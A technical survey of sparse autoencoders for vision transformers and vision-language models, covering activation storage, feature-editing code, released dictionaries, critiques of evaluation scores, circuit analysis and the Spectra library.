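A full crosscoder needs activations from all twelve layers, which take up 2.4 TB. One layer of ViT-L/14 takes up 1.35 TB because it produces 257 tokens per image, each with 1,024 numbers.

The alternative is to run the image model during training and discard each activation after use. ViT-B/32 needs roughly 4.4 billion multiplications for one image, and training a dictionary on the resulting 50 vectors needs roughly 11 billion. Recomputing activations therefore adds about 40% to the computation, which is often easier to accept than finding 197 GB of fast storage. It also allows a new random crop of each image in every epoch.

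For class tokens, by contrast, the model does about 19 times as much computation as the dictionary's training step, because it must process the whole image to produce one useful vector. The class tokens for all of ImageNet fit into 4 GB, so saving them once is clearly better than running CLIP over the dataset 96 times.

Saved activations also help researchers compare many settings. saev's *Guide* describes reading from disk, rather than training, as the slow step, so saev loads each batch once and uses it to train several dictionaries at once. The *Guide*'s example trains six, combining three sparsity weights with two sizes. saev names each folder of activations after a hash of the settings that produced it, so changing the model or layer creates a new folder, which prevents researchers from accidentally training on the wrong vectors.

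### Putting the dictionary back into the model

HookedSAEViT is a version of HookedViT with dictionaries attached. When the forward pass reaches a dictionary's hook point, the dictionary encodes and decodes the activation, and the rest of the model runs on the reconstruction. SAELens' *Usage Guide* documents the language-model counterpart, HookedSAETransformer, in detail. In HookedSAETransformer, feature activations have their own hook names, so a researcher can cache or edit them like any other activation.

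For one image in ViT-B/32, the residual stream after a block has 38,400 numbers, while the feature activations have 2.5 million, which take up about 10 MB. Caching only the features or positions of interest is usually better.

A reconstruction is never perfect, so replacing $x$ with $\hat x$ changes the output before anyone has edited a feature. To prevent this, the code can add the error $\varepsilon = x - \hat x$ back after decoding. Changing feature $j$ from $f_j$ to $f'_j$ then gives

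$$x' = x + (f'_j - f_j)\,d_j.$$

Setting $f'_j = 0$ ablates the feature, and $f'_j = 3f_j$ triples its activation. Multiplication has no effect where the feature is inactive, so adding "printed text" to an image without text requires setting $f'_j$ to a fixed value, perhaps one typical of images that contain text.

The same edit is short enough to write by hand on an ordinary HookedViT, for a dictionary with `encode` and `decode` methods like those in SAELens:

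```python
def scale_feature(x, hook, j=1234, factor=0.0):
    f = sae.encode(x)
    error = x - sae.decode(f)
    f[..., j] *= factor
    return sae.decode(f) + error

output = hooked_vit.run_with_hooks(
    images, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.9.hook_resid_post", scale_feature)]
)
```

With `factor=1.0`, the output should match the original model's apart from rounding. This tests only the code, because the error term makes up for any failure to reconstruct, so even a dictionary with random weights would pass. The error term may also contain some of the information that the researcher meant to remove. If an ablation has little effect, the model may not use the concept, or the dictionary may have captured only part of it.

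For a dictionary trained only on class tokens, the function should edit only `x[:, 0]`.

### What researchers have done with edited features

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) suppressed features to remove unwanted information from CLIP. This improved performance on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits; on Waterbirds, where the background misleadingly suggests the type of bird; and on typographic attacks, where it was the best defence published at the time. Suppression worked best in the middle layers. This makes sense for information that starts out in patches, because by the last layers the class token has already collected it and mixed it with other information.

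*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) trains a Top-K autoencoder for each dataset, without labels, and amplifies the features already active in the class token. In a test with CLIP ViT-L/14, the dictionary had ten features per dimension and $k = 128$, and the edit applied only to the last of 24 blocks. Classification accuracy rose on all three datasets, though by less than for the smaller ViT-B/16. The method doesn't require anyone to interpret the features, so the gains are evidence that the directions are useful for classification, but provide little evidence about whether each one matches a recognisable concept.

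### Other code for training on images

Researchers can also train a dictionary elsewhere and load it into Prisma for the interventions. An SAE consists of two matrices and two bias vectors, so it is easy to move as long as the hook point, token selection and normalization match.

| Library | What the user supplies | What it adds for images | Maintenance in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcomplete | a matrix of activations, one per row | visualisation, attribution and metrics for vision models | unclear |
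| saev | images and a supported ViT | recording by patch, pictures of features | public under Imageomics in July |
| dictionary_learning | batches of activations | nothing specific | unclear |
| Sparsify | a Hugging Face model and a dataset | nothing specific | unclear |
| SAELens | batches of activations | an example with ImageNet | active until at least shortly before TransformerLens 3.0 |

Overcomplete is the easiest to combine with other tools because it accepts a matrix of activations from any source. A short script can train an SAE on that matrix using `TopKSAE` and `train_sae`. The library also includes older dictionary learning methods that solve an optimization problem directly instead of training an encoder, so users can test whether they need an SAE. The developers emphasize experimentation, and users have to record and store the activations themselves.

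saev covers the whole process from a folder of images to pictures of individual features. Its author calls it "more of a framework, rather than a library", since efficient training depends on its system for saving activations. It also reports how evenly each batch samples images and patch positions, which can expose a badly shuffled dataset before it spoils a run. saev began as a copy of code by Hugo Fry, who had adapted Bloom's language-model trainer to CLIP, according to its package page. In July 2026 the repository belonged to the research organisation Imageomics and had 64 stars on GitHub, so users should expect a small community.

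dictionary_learning, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, came from language research, but its trainers work on any vectors of the right width. *Decoding Bias in Vision-Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, a thesis project, used it for Top-K and batch Top-K dictionaries on ImageNet. EleutherAI's Sparsify specializes in Top-K autoencoders and transcoders, and computes activations as it trains. Its standard route expects tokenized text, so an image project needs its own data loading. Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *DreamReader*, list both as suitable for vision, but that isn't evidence that anyone still maintains them. The date of the latest commit is worth checking before building on either.

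SAELens was originally designed for language models, which is how Prakash and colleagues describe it. Version 6 separated the training loop from the language-model code, so SAELens now accepts any Python iterator that yields batches of activations. Its documentation includes a sketch for a timm ViT-B/16. It offers standard, gated, JumpReLU and Top-K autoencoders, and its guide covers the beta of TransformerLens 3.

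The sketch needs some changes before serious use. It trains on a million vectors, which is about 5,000 images, and its shuffling buffer holds the tokens of only about 250 images. It includes the class token along with the patches. It normalizes colours with the usual ImageNet values, while timm's default weights for this model require a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 for every channel. With the wrong values, the code runs normally, but the dictionary learns from activations that the model wouldn't produce in ordinary use. Taking the preprocessing from timm's model configuration avoids this.

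## Released vision dictionaries and what their scores show

Researchers can often download a sparse dictionary for an image model instead of training one. Prisma has released the largest collection, and other groups have published dictionaries for larger CLIP models and other model families. Two surprising results in Prisma's tables look weaker given where the numbers come from: some reconstructions seem to improve CLIP, and an image patch seems to activate far more features than a piece of text does.

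### Which weights are public

Prisma's developers released more than 80 SAEs, covering all layers of a CLIP ViT-B/32 and a base-size DINO model, along with transcoders for all layers of CLIP. The Hugging Face card for one of the SAEs lists the image model as an OpenCLIP version trained on DataComp. OpenAI's original CLIP ViT-B/32 has the same name and vector length, so a Prisma dictionary will run on it without an error. But the two models were trained separately, so a direction that represents "fur" in one has no particular meaning in the other.

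The card has no metadata, so it lists no licence. Anyone who wants to redistribute the weights or build a product on them should ask the developers first, since a licence on a project's code doesn't automatically cover weights hosted elsewhere.

For ViT-L/14, *A suite of vision sparse autoencoders* offers eight dictionaries from 2024, each for the residual stream at a different layer. Each has 65,536 features, of which 32 are active per token, and was trained on 1.2 billion tokens from about 4.5 million LAION images. The release includes a checkpoint for roughly every 100 million tokens, so researchers can study how features form. The announcement credits earlier work by Gytis Daujotas, who trained an autoencoder for the image encoder of the Kandinsky image generator. Researchers can check a feature of that autoencoder by editing it and generating an image from the result with Kandinsky.

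Two more releases came out in 2026. *VisualScratchpad* comes with dictionaries for six of the 24 layers of CLIP ViT-L, including the layer whose output the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT-8B uses. *ViSAEBench* (Gohil, Sheng and Feng) provides 60 dictionaries for five ViT-B models, along with evaluation code. This set is the most useful for comparing image models because every dictionary was trained on the same ImageNet images.

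*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes plans to release weights for three models and notes on 6,600 hand-labelled features. The NeurIPS 2025 version links to a GitHub repository but still describes the release as upcoming, so it is worth checking that the files are available before planning a project around them.

| Release | Image model | Layers | Tokens | Training data | Weights |
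|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisma | CLIP ViT-B/32, DINO ViT-B | all | all, or class only | ImageNet | public |
| *A suite of vision sparse autoencoders* | CLIP ViT-L/14 | eight | all 257 | 1.2 billion tokens from LAION | public |
| *VisualScratchpad* | CLIP ViT-L | 2, 6, 10, 14, 18, 22 | patch-level | ImageNet, 2 million steps | public |
| Gohil and colleagues | five ViT-B models | see release | see release | ImageNet | public |
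| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | ViT, CLIP, DINOv2 | all | see release | see release | promised |

For the newest image models, published recipes for training dictionaries are easier to find than published dictionary weights. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) gives a recipe for the large versions of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Its patch dictionaries have 16,384 features and were trained on 100 million ImageNet patch tokens from the second-to-last layer. A separate class-token dictionary for DINOv3 has 4,096 features and was trained on two million tokens. SigLIP 2 has no conventional class token, so it has only a patch dictionary.

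### What the standard scores measure

Explained variance is the usual measure of reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}.$$

A dictionary scores 1 if it reconstructs activations perfectly and 0 if it always returns the average activation. Prisma's class-token dictionary for the last layer of CLIP scores 0.84.

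The choice of tokens affects this score. If a dictionary covers all 50 positions and the denominator uses a single average vector for all of them, the fixed differences between positions count as variance. A dictionary that returned each position's own average vector would then score above 0 without conveying anything about the image.

The share of live features is the percentage that activate on a test set at least once, or more often than a small threshold. Neither this share nor L0, the average number of active features per token, shows whether the features are meaningful.

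Recovered cross-entropy tests whether the rest of the model can still use the reconstruction. The researcher measures the model's loss three times: normally, with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and with zeros in its place. The score is

$$\frac{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{SAE}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{model}}}.$$

The score is 100% if the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if it raises the loss as much as replacing the activation with zeros does. Zeros are an easy baseline to beat because they are unlike anything the later layers normally receive. The activation's average over many images would be a stricter baseline.

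The result also depends on which tokens the researcher replaces and on the test data. *Line of Sight* (2025) reports this kind of score for a vision-language model and adds question-answering benchmarks. Accuracy fell slightly when reconstructions replaced only the image tokens, but fell almost to chance when they replaced the text tokens too. This was probably because the dictionaries were trained mostly on image captions, while the benchmarks used harder multiple-choice questions.

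### Live features by layer

In Prisma's class-token dictionaries, the share of live features rises from about 4% in early layers (about 2,000 of 49,152) to nearly 100% in late ones.

The class token explains many of the dead features in early layers, because after one or two attention layers it has collected only a little information about the picture. A dictionary doesn't need 49,152 features to describe so little variation. Poorly chosen training settings could also kill features, and a researcher could separate the two causes by training a dictionary with 2,000 features. If it reconstructs the class token as well as the larger one does, the dead features were surplus. Patch tokens differ between images from the start, so they are a better place to look for early features.

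At the last layer, the Hugging Face card lists no dead features and only ten that activate on fewer than one image in 100,000. Exactly 64 features are active per image, so the average feature activates on one image in 768. The card's average on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a lower rate, about one in 2,560, which means that some features activate much more often than most.

### Does a reconstruction improve CLIP?

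Prisma reports a recovered cross-entropy score of 103% for this same last-layer class-token dictionary. Taken literally, this means CLIP classifies ImageNet better with the reconstruction than with its own activation.

CLIP's normal loss in the table is 6.762, and replacing activations with zeros raises it to 6.908. The extra 3% is a percentage of that 0.146 difference, so it corresponds to a drop in loss of about 0.004.

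Both losses are strangely high. A model that gives each of the 1,000 classes the same probability has a loss of $\ln 1000$, or 6.908. CLIP's 6.762 is only slightly better, corresponding to a typical probability of 0.116% for the right class, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Yet CLIP models of this size choose the right class for well over half of ImageNet's images.

A missing temperature would explain this. Before applying the softmax, CLIP multiplies the cosines between image and caption vectors by a learned factor $\tau$, which is about 100 in trained models. If $s_j$ is the cosine for class $j$ and $c$ is the right class, then

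$$\text{loss} = -\tau s_c + \ln \sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{\tau s_j}.$$

Without the factor, $\tau = 1$, and even an ideal model with a cosine of 1 for the right caption and −1 for all others would have a loss of $\ln(1 + 999e^{-2}) \approx 4.91$. In practice the cosines differ only slightly, so the loss is close to $\ln 1000$ minus the margin by which the right caption's cosine exceeds the average cosine. A loss of 6.762 therefore corresponds to an average margin of about 0.15, which is ordinary for CLIP.

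The evaluation almost certainly left out the temperature, and the loss with zeroed activations is further evidence. If the class token is zero after the last block, the final layer norm turns it into a fixed vector, and CLIP's output is the same for every image. This output would normally be closer to some captions than to others. Suppose its cosine similarities to the captions have a standard deviation of 0.03. With $\tau = 100$, the scores would then have a standard deviation of 3, and the loss would be roughly 11 because the model would be confidently wrong about most images. With $\tau = 1$, these differences hardly matter and the loss stays at $\ln 1000$, as in Prisma's table.

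Without the temperature, the loss can fall even when predictions get worse. Suppose the right caption has a cosine of 0.30, one rival has 0.29 and the other 998 captions have 0.15. A reconstruction raises the right caption to 0.305 and the rival to 0.31. The loss without the temperature falls by 0.005, slightly more than in Prisma's table, although CLIP now ranks the rival first. With the factor of 100, the loss rises from 0.31 to 0.97.

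DINO's baseline loss is 1.885, which is plausible for a working ImageNet classifier. If replacing its activations with zeros reduces DINO to chance, the loss rises by about 5, or 34 times the rise for CLIP. Lowering the loss by 0.004 would then raise a DINO score by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The small improvement in CLIP could still be real. An early dictionary for the class token of CLIP ViT-L also lowered the model's loss on ImageNet, and that test used CLIP's own contrastive loss. This may be because a dictionary trained on ImageNet mainly reproduces the differences between ImageNet pictures and drops information that CLIP uses for other kinds of image. That information may only be noise when recognising ImageNet classes. If so, the gain should disappear on very different images, such as scanned documents or satellite photographs. So far, the 103% is good evidence that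 the reconstruction does little harm to the average margin, but very weak evidence that it helps. A proper test would restore the temperature and report accuracy next to the loss.

### Do image patches need more features than words?

Prisma's patch-level dictionaries for CLIP have more than 500 active features per patch, while a set of dictionaries for GPT-2 Small has between 12 and 74 per token. The two models are natural to compare because both have twelve blocks and vectors of 768 numbers. A description with 500 active features is not very sparse, since 768 numbers are enough to specify the vector exactly.

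Perhaps a patch contains more information than a text token. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, so identifying one takes less than 16 bits, whereas a 32×32 patch has 3,072 pixel values. This argument is strongest at the input, because deeper in the network a text token's vector also contains information from the words before it. A patch's 500 features may likewise depend more on what its vector has accumulated than on the original pixels.

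That suggests another explanation, that patches store information about the whole image as well as their own part of it. This fits the evidence that an object's class can be predicted from many background patches. But attention mixes information between tokens in language models too, so mixing alone can't account for a tenfold difference.

Training could also be responsible. With a weak L1 penalty, a ReLU encoder can leave hundreds of features slightly active, and L0 counts an activation of 0.001 the same as one of 10. A dictionary trained on too few images may lack specific features and combine many general ones instead.

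The remaining suggestion, adjusting for sequence length, isn't justified because L0 is already an average per token. Dividing 500 by CLIP ViT-B/32's 50 positions gives 10, which looks like a language model's figure but is a number of features per token per token. Dividing GPT-2's 74 by its maximum of 1,024 positions gives 0.07, which makes the relative gap larger.

Counting the distinct features active anywhere in an image would be a sensible related measure. With 50 patches and 500 active features per patch, the count ranges from 500, if every patch activates the same features, to 25,000, if no two patches share any. Dividing the count by the number of patches shows how much neighbouring tokens repeat one another, but it doesn't give the sparsity of a single token.

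Of these explanations, training has the most support from later dictionaries. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained several designs on the final layer of DINOv3 ViT-L/16, using only patch tokens. Their ReLU dictionary had 379 active features per patch and explained 83% of the variance. A Top-K version had only 64 but still explained 79%, and its features matched labelled objects better. This version also used Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of the dictionary to give a reasonable reconstruction without the rest.

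*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger difference between methods. Its ReLU dictionaries activated about half of all features on an average patch. A matching pursuit dictionary, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, activated 0.8%. For DINOv2 on a dataset of bird photographs, the matching pursuit dictionary also reconstructed the activations slightly better ($R^2$ of 0.99 against 0.97).

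Other work allows even fewer features. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) allows 12 per patch and 96 for the class token in DINOv2, and reports high reconstruction fidelity with few dead features. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) studied CLIP ViT-B/32's output vectors, which summarise the whole image, and found that 32 features worked best for matching images with captions.

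The number of active features per token also varies with the image model and the layer. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) applies the same training recipe to several models and layers. DINOv2's layer 6 had 552 active features per token, and SigLIP's layer 11 had 223. DINOv2's layer 11 had 76, but its dictionary was half as wide, which could account for part of the difference. Training each dictionary five times from different random starting points changed these numbers very little.

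| Image model and layer | Type of dictionary | Features in total | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | ReLU (Prisma) | 49,152 | more than 500 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16, last layer | ReLU | 16,384 | 379 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16, last layer | Matryoshka Top-K | 16,384 | 64 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16, second-to-last layer | Batch Top-K | 16,384 | 32 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, eight layers | Top-K | 65,536 | 32 |
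| DINOv2 ViT-B/14, second-to-last layer | Top-K | 8,192 | 12 |

The researchers chose the last number in each Top-K row, so it shows only that a dictionary can work with that many features per patch, not how many features a patch "really" has.

The number of active features also varies among language-model dictionaries. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for these dictionaries, recommends testing between 20 and 200 active features, and its experiments go up to 1,000. The range of 12 to 74 comes from one set of dictionaries for one small model. A fair comparison would train the same Top-K design on GPT-2 Small and a ViT-B and find the smallest $k$ at which each model keeps, say, 95% of its performance. Vision might still be denser, but the gap would probably be much smaller than in the original numbers.

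### Can people understand the features?

The most direct evidence comes from human ratings. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* trained Top-K dictionaries on every layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. The researchers then mixed pictures of what activates the features with similar pictures for the model's raw neurons. They rated 640 examples per layer as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which showed features and which showed neurons. They repeated the test with 16 people from outside the field. Both groups found the features clearly more interpretable than the neurons at every layer.

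Scores were lowest in the middle layers, where features often stood for things that are hard to name, such as the narrow space between two objects. Early features made sense only when the raters could see the exact patch. One detects L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lies within a single patch. In the second layer, the researchers found curve detectors that each respond most to one angle and together cover all angles, much like those in older convolutional networks. A feature in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

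Automatic scores are cheaper, but less reliable. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a method from language research that works as follows:

1. A captioning model describes each cell of a 4×4 grid laid over the image.
2. A language model reads the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate a feature, and guesses what the feature stands for.
3. Given only that guess and the captions of ten other images, five of which activate the feature strongly, it predicts the feature's activation in each cell.
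4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Across three image models and three datasets, the matching pursuit dictionaries averaged 0.35, the ReLU ones 0.26 and the Top-K ones 0.08. These Top-K dictionaries kept a fifth of all features active, a far larger share than usual for Top-K, so their low score is weak evidence of how a dictionary with 32 active features out of 65,536 would score.

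A small human study gives the method some support. Across 14 images, its scores correlated at 0.62 with those of 16 participants, but the confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87 and the test covered only two features. When the researchers shuffled the captions, the score fell to about zero, as expected. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because the captions may have missed the detail that the feature responds to.

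Chiaburu and colleagues also computed the monosemanticity score, which measures whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another. The NeurIPS 2025 paper that introduced the score found that dictionaries improve on raw neurons, and that sparsity and a large number of features help most. It validated the score in a large user study and released its code and benchmark data. Its dictionaries, trained on one vector per image, scored about 0.1 to 0.6, while Chiaburu and colleagues' patch-level dictionaries never exceeded 0.11. This may partly be because the score compares whole images, and two photographs can look completely different and still share a patch of fur. Across all their dictionaries, the monosemanticity score and the caption-based score did not correlate strongly with each other or with reconstruction quality.

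Beattie and colleagues ran a firmer test using ADE20K, a dataset of images in which people have outlined and labelled objects such as persons and toilets. For each class, they looked for the single feature that best picked it out. They had trained their dictionaries without these labels. The table gives the average precision over all classes, and the share of classes for which the best feature reached a precision score of at least 0.3.

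| Method | Image model | Explained variance | Average precision | Classes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | DINOv3 | 71% | 0.09 | 8% |
| ReLU | DINOv3 | 83% | 0.22 | 26% |
| Matryoshka Top-K | DINOv3 | 79% | 0.39 | 58% |
| Matryoshka Top-K | Perception Encoder | 88% | 0.11 | 9% |

The Perception Encoder, a model from Meta that learns from images and text, has the best reconstruction but nearly the worst match with objects, so someone choosing a dictionary by explained variance would pick one that matches objects poorly. Gohil and colleagues found the same problem in a comparison of 60 dictionaries. The choice of image model accounted for more than 60% of the variation in five of seven metrics, and for more than 90% in three. Reconstruction error was the only metric that depended most on the dictionary's own settings. Features from a masked autoencoder, a ViT that learns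 by filling in hidden patches, showed no more spatial structure than chance, whatever the settings. When a paper tests a new kind of dictionary on a single image model, its results may therefore mostly reflect the image model.

Beattie and colleagues also tested their method on three pairs of *Heliconius* butterfly species that have evolved to look almost identical. Biologists tell them apart by small details of the wings. For each pair, the researchers used only the species labels to rank features by how well they separated the two species, then asked an expert to examine the top five. Three to five of these features matched a known distinguishing trait, always including the highest-ranked one. This is a demanding test, because the traits are subtle and the expert had a definite standard for judging them. In a similar experiment with fish, body parts that covered few patches were much harder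 to recover.

### Would random directions score as well?

A dictionary can score well without having found the directions that the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues showed this by training four types of dictionary on artificial vectors, each built from about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as is likely in real networks, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. Top-K recovered the most, at 43%. All four found mainly the common directions.

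They then trained dictionaries on the language model Gemma 2 with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the normal dictionary, and its features were almost as easy for a language model to describe (0.88 against 0.90).

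The word "random" slightly overstates this result. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction orthogonal to that start, so it can still learn a good deal. When the directions could not move at all, explained variance fell to 58%. Even so, the small gap in interpretability scores is a problem for anyone who relies on those scores. The same comparison is easy to run on an image model, and a clear improvement over the frozen version would be evidence for a vision dictionary that explained variance and attractive example images don't provide.

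### Replacing the residual stream with features

Features are more useful if they also explain how a model reaches its answer. The residual replacement model is an attempt at this. It treats the features at each layer as the nodes of a graph, and connects the features of neighbouring layers. For a feature $u$ and a feature $d$ in the next layer, the strength of the connection is approximately

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u'),$$

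where $m$ is the score of the chosen class relative to the average class and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. The product estimates how much $u$ changes the class score through $d$ alone.

To find a circuit, the researchers start at the last layer and select the features with the largest effect on the class score. They then work back to the first layer, at each step choosing the features with the strongest connections to those already selected. They average each feature over all patches, which makes the graph small enough to read and the calculation about 200 times faster. But averaging also removes location, so a circuit may include "ear" and "grass" without showing where in the image either one appears.

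The main test measures how much of the class score remains when only the circuit's features keep their values and all others are set to their medians. On 1,500 ImageNet images, averaged over circuits of different sizes, feature circuits kept 94% of the score for the supervised ViT, 85% for DINOv2 and 82% for CLIP. Circuits of raw neurons kept 61%, 43% and 32%, and randomly chosen features about 30%. Much of the advantage came from a correction for the noisy gradients of vision transformers. Without it, CLIP's feature circuits kept only 52%.

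A second test removes the circuit and measures how much of the score disappears, but it is less informative because removing random features also cut the score by 78% to 90%. The researchers also switched off features in one layer of a circuit and checked whether the connected features in later layers weakened. For the supervised ViT, those later features lost 55% of their activation on average, compared with 36% in random circuits. The connections therefore reflect real influence, but the margin over random circuits is smaller than the 94% would suggest. The graph also has nodes for whatever each dictionary failed to reconstruct, so a circuit that depends on those nodes is partly uninterpreted.

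## Library support for models that take both images and text

LLaVA 1.5 has the usual three-part structure of a vision-language model (VLM), which TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.llava` module describes as a CLIP vision encoder, a projector and a LLaMA language model. The encoder is a vision transformer, ViT-L/14, that takes 336×336-pixel images and produces a class token and 576 patch tokens of 1,024 numbers each. LLaVA discards the class token and uses the patch tokens from the second-to-last block. The projector, two linear layers with a GELU between them, maps each patch token to a vector of the same length as the language model's token embeddings (4,096 numbers in the 7B version). The language model then processes the 576 projected vectors and the text tokens as one sequence.

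To study how such a model answers a question about a picture, a researcher may need hooks in all three parts and also has to find the image tokens within the text prompt. Text-to-image models have their own library, DreamReader, by Prakash and colleagues.

### Where the image sits in the sequence

In a plain ViT, a patch's position in the token sequence depends on its row, its column and the few learned tokens in front. In a VLM, the system message and any text before the image also come first, so rewording the prompt can move every image token. Neo and colleagues, who developed Spectra, describe further differences between models. Qwen2.5-VL puts an unbroken run of image tokens between a start marker and a different end marker. SmolVLM uses a single kind of boundary token and breaks up the image tokens with row markers.

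Projectors can also change the number of tokens. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder uses 14-pixel patches, and its projector merges each 2×2 block into one token that covers 28×28 pixels. An image 672 pixels wide and 448 high therefore has 48 × 32 = 1,536 tokens in the encoder but 24 × 16 = 384 in the language model. An object at pixel column 300 and pixel row 100 falls in column 10, row 3 of the merged grid, which makes it image token 3 × 24 + 10 = 82, counting from zero. Using the encoder's grid by mistake would give 7 × 48 + 21 = 357, which is also a valid image token but covers part of the bottom right of the picture.

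Resizing and cropping shift things again. Hugging Face's processor for LLaVA 1.5 scales a photograph until its shorter side is 336 pixels, then crops the centre. For a photograph of 800×600 pixels, the scale is 0.56 and the crop removes 56 pixels on the left and right. A point at $x = 120$, $y = 150$ moves to

$$x' = 0.56 \times 120 - 56 = 11.2, \qquad y' = 0.56 \times 150 = 84,$$

which is column 0, row 6 of the patch grid. Dividing the original photograph into 24 columns would give column 3 instead. A point at $x = 50$ is not in the model's input at all.

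A fairly portable way to find the image tokens is to search for the ID that the processor gives to all of them:

```python
is_image = inputs["input_ids"][0] == image_token_id
positions = is_image.nonzero().flatten()
ear = positions[row * grid_width + column]
```

Here `grid_width` is the width after merging. The search skips boundary and row markers because they have different IDs. It still gives the wrong token if the processor cuts a large image into tiles, because the tokens are then ordered tile by tile instead of across the whole image.

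### Spectra

Spectra's main class, `HookedVLM`, is a thin wrapper around a Hugging Face model. It keeps the `forward` and `generate` methods and adds `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks`. The two added methods are context managers, so the hooks are active only inside a `with` block, and Spectra removes them even if an error interrupts the run. The hook names resemble those in TransformerLens, with an `lm.` prefix for the language model.

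The following code replaces every image token at layer 15 with the one from another picture. `two` and `seven` are prepared inputs with the same question, and `photo` is one of the pictures:

```python
hook = "lm.blocks.15.hook_resid_pre"

with vlm.run_with_cache([hook]) as stored:
    vlm.forward(two)

layout = vlm.process_image(photo)
n = layout.grid_h * layout.grid_w
start, _ = vlm.get_image_token_range(seven)

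def swap(module, args, kwargs, output):
    output[0, start:start + n] = stored[hook][0, start:start + n]
    return output

with vlm.run_with_hooks([(hook, swap)]):
    result = vlm.forward(seven)
```

Both pictures must have the same token grid. In Qwen models the grid depends on image size, so a researcher should resize the pictures to match first. A similar edit, which replaces only the bottom row of image tokens, took Neo and colleagues 22 lines of code with Spectra and 50 with plain Hugging Face. The Spectra version is shorter mostly because the researcher doesn't have to look up token IDs, work out the merged grid or manage hooks.

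`get_image_token_range` returns the start and end of the image in the sequence, which is enough for LLaVA and Qwen. In SmolVLM, that range also includes row markers. The ID search is safer there, because adding a row and column offset to the start, as the code above does, would give an error that grows with each marker.

`process_image` applies the same crop as the model and returns an `ImageInfo` object with the cropped picture, the grid and the patch size. The object's `correct_bbox` method converts a bounding box from the original photograph to the cropped one, using a scale and an offset as in the LLaVA example, and a similar method converts segmentation masks. Neo and colleagues warn that the box correction doesn't cover models that cut images into tiles or take several crops. They list SmolVLM as supported, but its Hugging Face processor can also split large images, so drawing the token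 grid over a test image with Spectra's `patch_overview` is a useful check before relying on a converted box.

Like TransformerLens, Spectra has an adapter for each model family. Some checkpoints share a Hugging Face class but must be handled differently. For example, UI-TARS-1.5-7B has the same class as Qwen2.5-VL-7B but needs a different system prompt and extra special tokens. Spectra lets developers register an override for that one checkpoint instead of copying the whole adapter.

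Spectra's hooks add little time for most purposes. On 300 images with LLaVA 1.5 7B, an ordinary run took 24.0 seconds, and caching the hidden states raised this to 24.6. Caching attention weights took 30.9 seconds, compared with 26.7 for Hugging Face's built-in option, because Spectra recomputes the weights afterwards. Editing the residual stream of ten image tokens at every layer took 25.6 seconds, and editing the head outputs at those tokens took 41.4.

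### How Qwen3-VL counts objects

To demonstrate the library, Neo and colleagues followed up an odd result from earlier work on LLaVA 1.5. When researchers applied a logit lens to a single picture of five green apples, number words appeared at seemingly random background positions. Neo and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 100 images from CountBench, each showing two to nine objects. The model had to answer with just a number. They then applied the logit lens to every image token at every layer and recorded the top prediction.

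The model's answer appeared somewhere among the image tokens in 95 of the 100 images. This is a lenient measure, since a few hundred tokens and 36 layers give a number thousands of chances to appear. In 79 of those 95 images, the model's answer was also the number that appeared most often, which is better evidence. The model's answer may be wrong, so the result doesn't show that the correct count appears.

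Each token in this language model attends only to earlier ones. If the image comes before the question, as in the paper's sample code for Qwen2.5-VL, the image tokens can't depend on the question, so the same numbers would appear if the user had asked about the colour of the sofas instead of a count.

The numbers appeared at about 31 positions per image. These positions rarely coincided with tokens of unusually large norm, of which there were about 11 per image: only 2.3% of the large-norm tokens were also number positions. (The paper calls the large-norm tokens "register tokens", but they are ordinary image tokens, not the learned registers of models like DINOv2.)

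Next, the researchers set the number positions to zero at the input of the language model and applied the logit lens to the remaining image tokens. They report a drop from 30.8 positions to 11.8, but the 11.8 positions are all new, because no number had appeared at the remaining tokens before. The appearance of numbers in new places fits the paper's suggestion that the model uses these tokens as a scratchpad. Zeroing an equal number of random tokens would show whether the effect is specific to the number positions.

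Zeroing the input also left some information about the image at the zeroed positions, because Qwen3-VL has a mechanism named DeepStack. It takes additional features from earlier blocks of the vision encoder and adds them to the image positions inside the language model, according to TransformerLens' commit notes on GitCode.

To test whether the model uses the numbers, the researchers blocked attention from the final position to all the number positions, in every layer and head. Only 4 of 100 answers changed. Neo and colleagues suggest that the information is redundant across tokens. A simpler possibility is that the final position can still read the count from the words of the question, which can attend to the number positions. Blocking attention from all the text tokens to the number positions would prevent this.

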